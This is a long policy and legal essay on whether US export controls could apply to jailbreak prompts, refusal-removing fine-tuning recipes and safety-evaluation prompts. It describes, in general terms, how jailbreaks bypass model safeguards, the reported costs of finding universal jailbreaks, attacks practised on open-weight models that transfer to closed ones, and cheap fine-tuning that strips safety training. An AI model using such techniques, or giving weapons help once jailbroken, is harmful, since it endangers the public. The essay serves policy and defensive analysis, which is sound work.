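# Can jailbreak prompts and fine-tuning recipes be regulated like dual-use technical data?

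## The three kinds of text and the two bodies of law

Export controls are laws that restrict what people may send abroad, for reasons of national security and foreign policy. They cover goods, such as radar parts and advanced chips, and information, such as blueprints, manufacturing know-how and some source code. Emailing a controlled drawing to a customer overseas counts as an export, so an American engineer may need a government licence before sending it.

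Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, have led to new kinds of sensitive text. Users write prompts that get a model to give help its developer meant it to withhold. Programmers write instructions for retraining a model until it stops refusing. Safety testers write prompts to find out how much dangerous help a model can give. The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two Anthropic models, already applied US export law to AI models themselves. Whether that law can also cover prompts and retraining instructions depends largely on the kind of text.

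### Safeguards and the texts that get around them

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. In training, developers reward a model for declining dangerous requests and show it known attacks so that it learns to resist them. Filters are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Monitoring means watching for signs of misuse and cutting off the users responsible. On Claude Fable 5, Anthropic combines safety training, filters that it calls classifiers, limits on access and offline monitoring, on the theory that one layer will catch what another misses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still at a relatively high rate.

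A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it bypasses its safeguards, without changing the model itself. For example, a user might disguise a request, or split it into pieces that each look harmless, so that the model answers instead of refusing. The text of a jailbreak need not contain any facts about weapons or hacking, because the dangerous knowledge can come entirely from the model. Jailbreaks therefore fit poorly into a body of law built around the content of documents. They also stop working over time. In their review, Bengio and colleagues describe a cycle in which developers patch weaknesses and attackers look for new ones. Developers need concrete examples of a failure before they can train a model against it, so a jailbreak posted in public informs them as well as would-be attackers. Jailbreaks are also common. One project cited in the same review crowd-sourced more than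 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

A fine-tuning recipe is used to change the model itself, not the conversation with it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on additional data, usually to suit it to some task. The recipes at issue here are instructions for doing this so that the model stops refusing harmful requests, and they may come with the data and the code. Researchers have tried to build models that resist such tampering, but *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites work in which fewer than 100 training examples undid the protection. People who use a model altered in this way no longer need a jailbreak prompt.

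An elicitation prompt is a prompt, or set of prompts, designed to get a model's best performance on a task. Developers and outside testers use such prompts to judge whether a model is safe to release. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes three kinds of biology test: short questions on weapons knowledge, extended conversations about design, and multistep challenges in which the model drafts laboratory protocols. Testers also record how easily a jailbreak defeats the safeguards, so a prompt set may well include jailbreaks. Unlike a typical forum jailbreak, elicitation prompts take subject expertise to write. Only someone who understands toxin production can write a question about it that separates good answers from bad ones, and the wording or marking key may reveal some of that understanding.

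How useful any of these texts is depends on who holds the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output) on computers it controls. Users reach the model through a website or a programming interface, so the developer can tighten a filter or close an account. Anyone can download and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse the release. The developer also can no longer see who runs the copies or for what purpose, and one person's altered copy can spread to many others. However, Tse, Galeev and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and skill to run and retrain, which for now concentrates the risk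 among well-resourced actors.

The line between closed and open models is blurred because many companies let customers fine-tune closed models as a paid service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a policy paper sceptical of restricting open models, cites an experiment in which researchers carried out the same fine-tuning attack on OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo and on the open-weight Llama-2. Still, the company hosting a closed model also hosts the altered version and can withdraw it.

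This is the difference that matters to a regulator, because when a jailbreak works on a closed model, there is a company to hold responsible. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* even argues that this company is the exporter of any controlled information the model produces, and that a user's jailbreak would not automatically excuse it. When users download a model and run it themselves, no company stands between them and its answers, and the fine-tuning recipe may be one of the few things left to regulate.

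### Three running examples

Three invented cases make these differences easier to handle.

The posted prompt is an English-language jailbreak about a paragraph long. Its American author put it on a public forum, where anyone with a browser can read it. It works on at least one widely used closed model and contains no technical facts about weapons.

The fine-tuning recipe consists of a few pages of explanation, a dataset and a training script. A person with suitable hardware can follow it to produce a copy of a particular open-weight model that no longer refuses requests. The law does not always treat prose, data and working code alike. Export law also treats publishing the recipe very differently from passing it privately to a few acquaintances.

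The evaluator, a safety tester in the United States, uses her prompt set to check whether a new model gives help relevant to weapons. She has not published it, and she wants to send it to a colleague who is a foreign citizen. This is ordinary work, since many of the world's top biosecurity experts are foreign nationals, as Bloomfield and colleagues note. In October 2025, OpenAI complained to the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". Of the three authors, the evaluator has the best motives, but she may also have the most to worry about under the current rules.

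### How export licensing works

Two sets of US regulations are relevant. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items, meaning those with both civil and military uses, and many ordinary items. The EAR don't cover items under the State Department's exclusive control, so an exporter has to check early on whether an item is on the ITAR's military list.

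BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five facts that determine an exporter's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The exporter first looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a number and usually one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. If a chart marks any of those reasons for the destination country, the exporter needs a licence unless a written exception applies. An item that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry is classed as EAR99 and needs no licence for most destinations.

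Other prohibitions depend on the recipient and the use, and they also cover items that are not on the list. An ordinary item can need a licence if it is going to a weapons programme. These prohibitions can therefore apply to items too new to have their own entry.

The ITAR, whose control list is the US Munitions List, has a simpler structure than the EAR but is stricter in practice. The eCFR's *General Policies and Processes*, part of the government's online text of the regulations, requires an exporter to get the Directorate's approval before exporting a defence article, unless an exemption applies. The recipient's intended use matters less than under the EAR. A note in Lexaris' *22 CFR Part 120*, a copy of the opening part of the ITAR, provides that a civilian or military purpose after export is not by itself a factor in whether the rules apply.

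Bloomfield and colleagues describe how the EAR and the ITAR differ. For certain biological technologies, the EAR requires no licence when the destination belongs to the Australia Group, whose 43 members cooperate against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The ITAR has exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, but they don't cover controlled information about biological agents. Authorisation under either set of rules can take a month or more, while competition pushes AI companies to finish their evaluations in weeks.

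Information fits into this scheme because the regulations count it as something a person can export. The ITAR's term for it is technical data and the EAR's is technology. Both roughly mean information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, though many cases depend on the exact definitions. It makes no difference who or what wrote the information. According to Just Security, a schematic for a missile guidance system poses the same risk in a leaked document as in a chat window. Both sets of rules exclude information that is already public, but on different conditions. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, information that does not meet the definition of technology is not subject to the EAR, which is a point in favour of the posted prompt's author.

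Sending controlled information across a border is an export. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's country. A conversation or a look at a screen can count as a release if it reveals the information. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a red-teamer (a tester who plays the attacker) in Washington who sends evaluation results to a colleague in Palo Alto, California, who is a British citizen. If the results contain controlled information, the red-teamer has exported it to the United Kingdom.

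The EAR's rule would not apply if the colleague had been a permanent resident of the United States, as BIS's *Deemed exports* explains. The two regimes also differ on which nationality counts. The EAR uses a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while the ITAR counts every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residency, according to Boston College's guide *Key Definitions*. A colleague who gave up Chinese citizenship to become British would count as British under the EAR and as both Chinese and British under the ITAR.

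All of this assumes that the sender knows the recipient. The evaluator does, so she can look up her colleague's nationality and apply for a licence. The author of the posted prompt is not writing to anyone in particular, so the questions about destination, user and use have no single answer. Just Security describes the same problem with chatbots, which serve potentially anonymous users worldwide under rules designed for transfers between known parties.

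### How courts treat laws on speech

A licence requirement for a paragraph of text might raise a free-speech question, unlike one for a machine part. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. For any law that restricts words, it helps to separate coverage from protection. Coverage is whether the First Amendment applies at all. It does not apply to some uses of language, such as an agreement to fix prices, which courts punish without any free-speech inquiry. Protection is whether a speaker whose words are covered wins, given the government's reasons for the restriction.

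To decide that, courts choose a level of scrutiny. Strict scrutiny usually applies when a law singles out speech for its content. The government must then show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and the government usually fails. Intermediate scrutiny usually applies when a law aims at something other than the message but still burdens speech. The law must then serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, and the government wins far more often. Courts are especially wary of a prior restraint, which is a rule or order that stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the government block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. An export licence for information looks like a prior restraint because the sender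 must ask permission before communicating.

### Four separate questions

"Can the government regulate jailbreaks like weapons blueprints?" runs together four questions that can have different answers.

Whether current rules cover such text depends on their definitions and exclusions, and the answer may differ from one text to another. For example, an evaluator's prompt set could contain controlled information about a toxin while the posted prompt contains none.

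If officials or Congress wanted to rewrite the rules to cover jailbreaks, adding an entry to a control list would be a familiar procedure. But it would be hard to draft an entry that describes a jailbreak well enough for an exporter to tell it from an odd but innocent prompt. The agency also needs authority from Congress for what it does.

A court could strike down a rule under the First Amendment even if the rule is clear and properly made. It might also uphold the rule only in part, for instance as applied to the training script in the fine-tuning recipe but not to the pages of explanation.

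The legality of a licence requirement doesn't determine whether it would work. A court could uphold one that achieves almost nothing, because people abroad also write jailbreaks and a forum post can be copied before any official reads it. A court could also strike down a requirement that would have limited how many people had a dangerous recipe.

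## What a recipient gains from a jailbreak or a recipe

Keeping a text from someone prevents little harm if they could do the same damage without it. A weapons blueprint is useful in itself, because someone with a workshop and the right materials can build from it, and it will be as accurate in ten years as it is today. A posted jailbreak prompt gets a user past a model's safeguards, but everything dangerous comes from the model. The prompt's value therefore depends on what the model can do, and lasts only until the developer blocks it.

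The fine-tuning recipe also adds nothing to what the model knows, but a developer cannot block its use on a copy of the model that someone has already downloaded. The evaluator's prompt set is most like a blueprint, because a reader may learn something from its questions without typing them into a model.

Whether a restriction makes sense therefore depends largely on facts outside the text of the prompt or recipe. A regulator would want to know what a model without its safeguards adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks the method works for, and how much skill it takes. The regulator would also want to know how long the method keeps working, whether it works on other models, and whether anyone can withdraw it.

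### A draft scale for severity

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for grading jailbreaks, shortly after a dispute with the US government over how serious one jailbreak was. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the security industry uses to grade software flaws from 0 to 10. A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes.

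| Axis | Question | Low or zero score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools do the same job | The model gives expert-level output or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work on? | One vulnerability only | Many different tasks |
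| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Anyone can find it online |

The grader scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, however famous or easy to use it is. Otherwise the grader scores the other three axes and converts the sum of all four scores into a provisional level.

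A jailbreak scores lower on capability gain if it produces many answers but only a few work, because the attacker still needs the hacking expertise to pick out the good ones. Ease of weaponization concerns skill at handling language models instead, so a jailbreak could help expert hackers a great deal and still be hard to use.

Graders can raise the provisional level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has already produced something severe, such as a hard-to-find flaw in widely used software; the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another known weakness. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports Anthropic's examples from the two ends of the scale: CJS-4 for a publicly shared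 prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and CJS-0 for a jailbreak that yields a database attack found in common tutorials.

The posted prompt would get the full score for discoverability and probably a high one for ease of weaponization, since a reader only has to paste it in. Its author is partly responsible for both scores. If she had told only the developer, discoverability would have scored zero, so posting the prompt made it more severe.

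A severity score that rises with discoverability fits awkwardly with export law's exclusion for public information, since a jailbreak would tend to escape control just as its score rose. It makes sense to score a published text as more severe because more people can misuse it, and to exclude it from control because a licence requirement can no longer keep it from them. A control on sharing can be most effective while few people know the jailbreak exists.

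### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, a logging tool used by Java applications worldwide. The flaw became public in December 2021, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave it the maximum CVSS severity score of 10 (Beraud, 2024).

Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell at two different times. In December 2021, assuming no other tool or model could find the flaw, the jailbreak gives an attacker something new and valuable. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that leads a model to it adds nothing. Its capability gain is zero, which ends the scoring at CJS-0. The scores differ because other tools can now find the flaw, even though the model does the same thing in both cases and the flaw is just as damaging to an unpatched system.

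The jailbreak behind the June 2026 order on Fable 5 raised the same issue. Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), all eight other models the company tested, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the technique gave an attacker almost nothing new. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents*, which the think tank CNAS (2026) published while Fable 5 was still offline, described the jailbreak's severity as contested.

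A moving baseline is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but it would make a strange legal test. A person who wanted to share a jailbreak would have to know what every rival model and scanner could do that week, and the answer could change even if the jailbreak's text stayed the same. Because the baseline also includes other AI models, one developer's poor safeguards would, taken literally, make jailbreaks on everyone else's models less severe, at least up to the level of help that the poorly guarded model can give.

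CNAS proposes universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion as a different set of axes for government use. Universality and unlocks roughly match Anthropic's breadth and capability gain. Depth, which Anthropic's axes don't include, distinguishes a jailbreak that works for a single exchange from one that survives a long conversation or an extended task in which the model acts on its own. Diffusion runs from one sophisticated team, through less capable groups that share methods, to a technique and finally a finished prompt that anyone can read. The last step matters for any rule about text because a reader can use a finished prompt with almost none of the work needed to apply a described technique.

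The risk from a jailbreak also depends on where the model is running, which neither set of axes fully captures. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a practitioner's newsletter article, points out that the same technique poses very different risks on a customer-service chatbot and on a model that controls a company's live systems. It also warns against relying on a single severity score. For years federal agencies set deadlines for fixing software flaws by CVSS score, although the score does not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced that approach with a broader decision framework.

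There is no settled standard for rating jailbreaks yet. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a CVSS-style system.

### How hard jailbreaks are to find

If an attacker can find a new jailbreak for a few dollars, withholding an existing one adds only that much to the attacker's costs. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimated the cost of finding a new jailbreak for four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI's researchers broke known jailbreaks into basic components and built software to recombine them. They then ran several hundred thousand prompts seeking help with chemical, biological, cyber and related attacks. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

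The cost of finding a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold. For Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every domain tested cost $58 to develop, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their method would cost more than $14,000.

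These figures are rough and could be too low or too high. The prices understate the cost for most people, who would first have to build comparable software. But the headline figures also assume an attacker who puts in little effort, and on some models expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The stronger models were broken too. Within days, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a universal jailbreak had drawn cyberattack help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave runs FAR.AI.

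Expert testing shows how quickly the advantage can shift from defenders to attackers. CNAS reports that in January 2026 testers made over 198,000 attempts across more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's defences. In February the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed a stronger automated attack method. By April the institute had found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. It also broke Fable 5's safeguards for single exchanges within hours and extended that jailbreak to longer tasks within days.

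Jailbreaks still sometimes work on newer models. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, put the chance that one jailbreak attempt would get chemical-weapons help at 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, which real ones may not be, the chance that at least one of 20 would work is about 69% for Gemini 4 Neon and 25% for GPT-6.2 Astra. More attempts also give the developer more chances to notice and close the account.

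Together, these results suggest that restricting sharing would achieve least for poorly guarded models, where replacements are easy to find. It might achieve more for a jailbreak that took an expert team weeks to find on a well-guarded model. An official couldn't tell from the posted prompt's wording which kind it is.

### How jailbreaks spread between people and models

Much of the raw material is already public. Some of the components that worked in FAR.AI's tests came from forums and code repositories, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that a simple search could turn up such material in about fifteen minutes. Prominent jailbreakers also announce their results. SecurityWeek reported that, shortly after Fable 5's release, someone known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have bypassed its restrictions.

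Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram was training members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals had also used jailbreaks. The reports show that malicious users want jailbreaks, but not how much jailbreaks added to what these groups could already do, which is what capability gain is supposed to measure.

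A universal jailbreak works on many requests to one model, but it may not work on another company's model. Jailbreaks that work across models are said to transfer. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes attacks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that then worked on frontier systems. An attacker can therefore practise on a private copy of an open-weight model, where no company is watching, before trying a closed one.

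A jailbreak that works on several developers' models is more useful to attackers, but more developers also have a reason to see it. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) found that researchers often report a flaw to only one developer or to none. The other affected companies then lack the information they need to fix it.

### What a patch can and can't do

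A developer that learns of a jailbreak on a closed model can usually defend against it. For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, according to *Redeploying Fable 5*, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Access returned less than three weeks after the government's order. However, the classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

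How long a jailbreak works depends heavily on whether the developer acts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers can usually fix the jailbreaks they know about, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Google is less optimistic and has said that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Some reports seem to lead to no action. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI, the developer of Grok, a universal jailbreak with screenshots that included partly redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A jailbreak like that could remain useful for months, though its author can't know how long.

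Patching one jailbreak still leaves others to be found. Resilient Cyber describes a proof, published in June 2026 by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't show that the prompts that get through are easy to find, and FAR.AI's results show that developers can make finding them much harder. That difficulty and the company's ability to patch limit what a reader gains from any particular jailbreak on a closed model.

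A fine-tuning recipe stays useful longer than a jailbreak prompt, because developers can't patch the copies of a model that users have already downloaded. It can also be cheap to use, as when researchers reversed the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Llama 2 is an older model, and the largest current ones need much more hardware, but removing safeguards still costs a tiny fraction of what training the model did.

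A recipe that removes a model's refusals gives its user only what the model can already do. Removing refusals from a model that is weak in virology doesn't make it better at virology. The recipe therefore loses value mainly when newer models offer the same help openly, or when safeguarded models offer better help to legitimate users and defenders. This decline is slower than the one a patch causes, and nobody controls its timing.

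A published fine-tuning recipe is hard to recall. Officials can ask a website to take it down, but they can't retrieve copies that readers have saved. Even if they could, altered copies of the model might still be in circulation, and the people using those don't need the recipe. A posted jailbreak prompt can't be recalled either, but the developer of a closed model can make it useless, so the recipe is more like a leaked blueprint than the prompt is.

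Anthropic's scale covers ways of prompting a model, so it does not strictly apply to the recipe. If it did, the recipe would score high on breadth because it removes refusals across many subjects at once. Anthropic also lists the lack of a quick fix as a reason to raise a severity level.

### What defenders gain from the same text

Developers and independent testers need jailbreaks too. MLCommons, an industry consortium, has built a benchmark around publicly shared jailbreaks. Testers measure how often a model responds safely to a standard set of requests, then repeat the test with the jailbreaks applied. MLCommons calls the difference between the two rates the resilience gap. Buyers and officials can compare models this way only if testers have the jailbreaks.

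FAR.AI's comparison also depended on publicly available techniques, and every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack with an existing defence. A rule that kept those techniques from independent testers would have made the worst models look better than they were.

Testing does not always require publication, however. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private because later scores would be unreliable if new models were trained on them. The evaluator has the same reason to share her prompt set with only a few people, and her questions might also reveal something about weapons. She still needs to send the set to her foreign colleague. For her, the useful distinction is between colleagues and the public, but export law also distinguishes colleagues by nationality.

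Software security offers a partial precedent for sharing more widely. Anthropic notes that security researchers have long held that finding flaws and responsibly disclosing them helps defenders more than attackers, and that the US government has generally agreed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to share jailbreaks with one another and let researchers discuss their findings after a fix, but they consider it unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak before the developer has patched it. By that standard, whoever posted the prompt did so too early, even if the developer later learned from it.

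The case for publishing a complete fine-tuning recipe is weaker. Researchers who want to build tamper-resistant models need realistic attacks to test them against, and evidence that an attack works can help a developer decide whether to release the next model's weights. But publication can't lead to a patch for model copies already in circulation. An attacker with the right hardware can use the recipe immediately, before defenders can benefit from it in a future model.

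## When information counts as controlled technical data

Apart from classified material and a few other special cases, the ITAR and the EAR control information because it helps someone make or use an item on a control list. Neither includes a test of how dangerous a text is, so a text that would greatly help an attacker may need no licence, while a routine note about a manufacturing process may need one. For jailbreak prompts and fine-tuning recipes, the difficulty is identifying a listed item that they help someone make or use.

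### The two definitions

The ITAR's main definition of technical data, in the eCFR's *Technical data*, covers information required to design, develop, make, operate, repair, test, maintain or modify a defence article. Blueprints, plans and instructions qualify. The definition also includes classified information about defence articles, information under an invention secrecy order (which stops an inventor from disclosing an invention), and software "directly related" to defence articles. It excludes public-domain information, basic marketing descriptions, and the general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles that schools and universities commonly teach.

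The ITAR also controls defence services, which include helping a foreign person to design, produce, operate or use a defence article. Military training counts too, and the text that Stony Brook University reproduces for its staff includes training aids and military advice. Help can be a defence service even if it relies entirely on public information, so an American who coached a foreign engineer in using a jailbroken model to design a missile part might need approval. Teaching someone to jailbreak a chatbot in general would not be enough, because the help must concern a defence article.

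The EAR uses the term "technology" for the information needed to develop, produce or use an item, or to carry out a single task such as operating or repairing it. But most entries on the Commerce Control List cover only the technology "required" for a listed item, which BIS defines narrowly as the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions".

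BIS illustrates this with a product that is on the list only if it runs at 400 MHz or faster. With methods A, B and C, a manufacturer can make a version that runs at 399 MHz at most, and adding methods D and E lets it make one that runs at 400. Only D and E are "required", although making the listed product takes all five. The manufacturer could send A, B and C abroad without the licence that D and E might need.

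Many entries set no numerical threshold. Some military aircraft are controlled simply because they are for military use, and any technology peculiar to that use counts, however minor. How much information is controlled therefore depends heavily on how BIS describes the item.

BIS clarifies "peculiarly responsible" in a related definition, using the example of a garage-door opener. Someone could use the opener to send a signal to an explosive charge, but BIS does not treat an item as specially designed for detonation just because someone could misuse it that way. The opener does not qualify because it lacks the range and advanced encoding that detonation equipment usually needs.

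The ITAR uses "required" in its definition of technical data but still has no matching definition of the word. In 2015 BIS proposed definitions of "required" and "peculiarly responsible" in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, and the State Department proposed comparable ones for the ITAR. Without a definition, a person holding information about a defence article cannot safely assume that only the D and E portion matters.

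### What a jailbreak could be required for

A jailbreak could be linked to three things: the model, the model's weights, or the weapon that the model's answer describes.

The Commerce Control List has no entry for general-purpose AI models, so information about operating one is at most EAR99 and usually needs no licence. Listing the model would not necessarily change that. Many entries control technology for the "use" of an item, and BIS has long read "use" to require all six of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. A prompt only helps someone operate the model, so to control prompts BIS would have to write an entry that names operation separately.

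Whether a jailbreak counts as controlled technical data would then depend on what made the model a controlled item. If BIS listed models that score above some level on a test of biological knowledge, the jailbreak would fall outside the definition, because the score comes from the model's training and the jailbreak adds nothing to it. If BIS instead listed models that give users detailed help with weapons, the same jailbreak would resemble methods D and E and arguably fall inside the definition, because it makes a model with working safeguards give ordinary users that help.

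The prompt's link to the weapon is weaker. Someone who makes a toxin from a jailbroken model's answer relies on the technical information in that answer. The posted prompt contains none of that information, and a different prompt could have produced the same answer. Like the garage-door opener, the prompt can contribute to something harmful without having the properties that the control covers.

A regulator's best reply is that a jailbreak works like a password, but BIS would have to amend the EAR's definition of "access information" to cover jailbreaks. The term currently covers information that unlocks encrypted technology, such as passwords and decryption keys. Anyone who passes on such information, knowing that this will release controlled technology without the necessary authorisation, needs the same authorisation as for sending the technology itself. Jailbreaks don't fit this definition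 because a model's weights are not encrypted blueprints, and the same jailbreak may produce accurate instructions, plausible errors or another refusal.

ECCN 5A004 (an ECCN is an entry's number on the Commerce list) fits jailbreak prompts much less well than its wording suggests. It covers equipment for "defeating, weakening or bypassing" information security, which in practice means code-breaking equipment and tools that get past a device's login controls to copy raw data from its memory. A jailbreak prompt doesn't break codes or copy raw data from a device. The entry also exempts tools limited to "jail-breaking", which here means removing a manufacturer's restrictions from a device such as a phone. The entries for intrusion software raise separate problems.

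An ordinary prompt is probably not software either. The EAR define a program as a sequence of instructions in, or convertible into, a form that a computer can execute, and a language model takes a prompt as input without converting it into executable code. The training script in the fine-tuning recipe, however, is clearly a program.

The recipe also fits the definition of technology more easily than the prompt does. Under a note to that definition, modifying the design of an existing item creates a new item, and information about the modified design is technology for developing or producing the new item. The recipe's explanation can therefore count as technology for a new model that doesn't refuse. Even then, a list-based licence requirement applies only if the new model, or some part of it, is on the list.

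### The control on model weights, 2025–2026

For 22 months the list did include some model weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created ECCN 4E091. The entry covered the parameters (weights and other learned values) of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. BIS used training computation as a stand-in for capability and said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

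Exporting such weights would have needed a licence for every destination. BIS planned to presume denial except for the United States and 18 other places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies from those places could also have used a licence exception if they met security conditions. The requirement would not have applied to deemed exports to employees of companies headquartered there. Customers could still have used the models through websites and APIs.

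BIS excluded all published weights. It reasoned that the benefits of open-weight models, including for safety research, outweighed their risks for now. It also excluded closed models less capable than the best open one, since an adversary would have little reason to steal a model worse than one it could download.

The entry also excluded models made by fine-tuning published weights, provided the additional training used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the training needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. Removing refusals takes far less. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter and each token (a short chunk of text). Retraining a model with a trillion parameters on ten million tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, and the exclusion allowed more than 300,000 times that.

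One reason BIS gave for controlling model weights was that access to them makes safeguards easier to remove. But it did not control the instructions for removing safeguards. Even full enforcement of ECCN 4E091 would not have required a licence for the fine-tuning recipe or the altered open-weight model.

The government never enforced the framework. The Commerce Department announced that decision on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the framework. Accounts of what happened next differ because the announcement came in two versions. According to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's auditing office, the web page said that Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF said it had "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO that the framework would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department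 finished a new rulemaking.

That took another year and a half. BIS sent the White House a final rule in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, GAO concluded that the framework was still legally in effect, and that the policy of not enforcing it was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) still described the rescission as informal.

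BIS formally rescinded the framework on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. The rule kept a few parts of the framework that concern chips but deleted ECCN 4E091, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) confirms. From May 2025 until then, the framework was not enforced but had not been rescinded.

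### When the model's answer is the controlled information

A model's answer can be technical data even if the prompt that produced it is not. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading US developers with the help of an expert who used to decide ITAR classifications for the State Department. The institute reported in Just Security that every model produced information likely to count as ITAR technical data in at least one category of weapon. The testers asked plain questions and used no jailbreaks. They did not build anything to check whether the answers were right, so the results don't show how useful the information would be.

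If the person asking is in China, someone has arguably exported that text. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of the item. The ITAR don't explicitly define the term but seem to use it in a similar way. The user abroad is the recipient, so Just Security concludes that the exporter is the company that built the model and gave the user access. That company chooses the filters, screens the users and can refuse service.

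Just Security argues that a company whose model is tricked into releasing controlled data can be liable even though it didn't decide to send anything, because imperfect control is still control and civil liability for export violations is strict. The government therefore need not prove intent or carelessness. This is a plausible reading of rules written for shipments and emails, but neither agency had endorsed it when the article appeared. It would also be hard to comply with, since classifying a single technical document can take an expert hours and a chatbot answers in seconds.

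The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS has generally seen no export when a foreign user runs software on an American server without downloading it. This long-standing view assumed that the user received no controlled technology, so it doesn't settle how to treat model answers that may contain some. The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 raised the separate issue of whether access to a model is itself a release.

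A user can also be the exporter. If an American in Ohio jailbreaks a model and reads the answer, there is no export. If the answer contains controlled information and she emails it to a friend in Brazil, she is the exporter, just as if she had copied it from a company manual. Whoever wrote the jailbreak has exported nothing in either case. The EAR also forbid aiding or causing someone else's violation, but liability for that would depend on what the writer knew and did, and the jailbreak still wouldn't be technical data.

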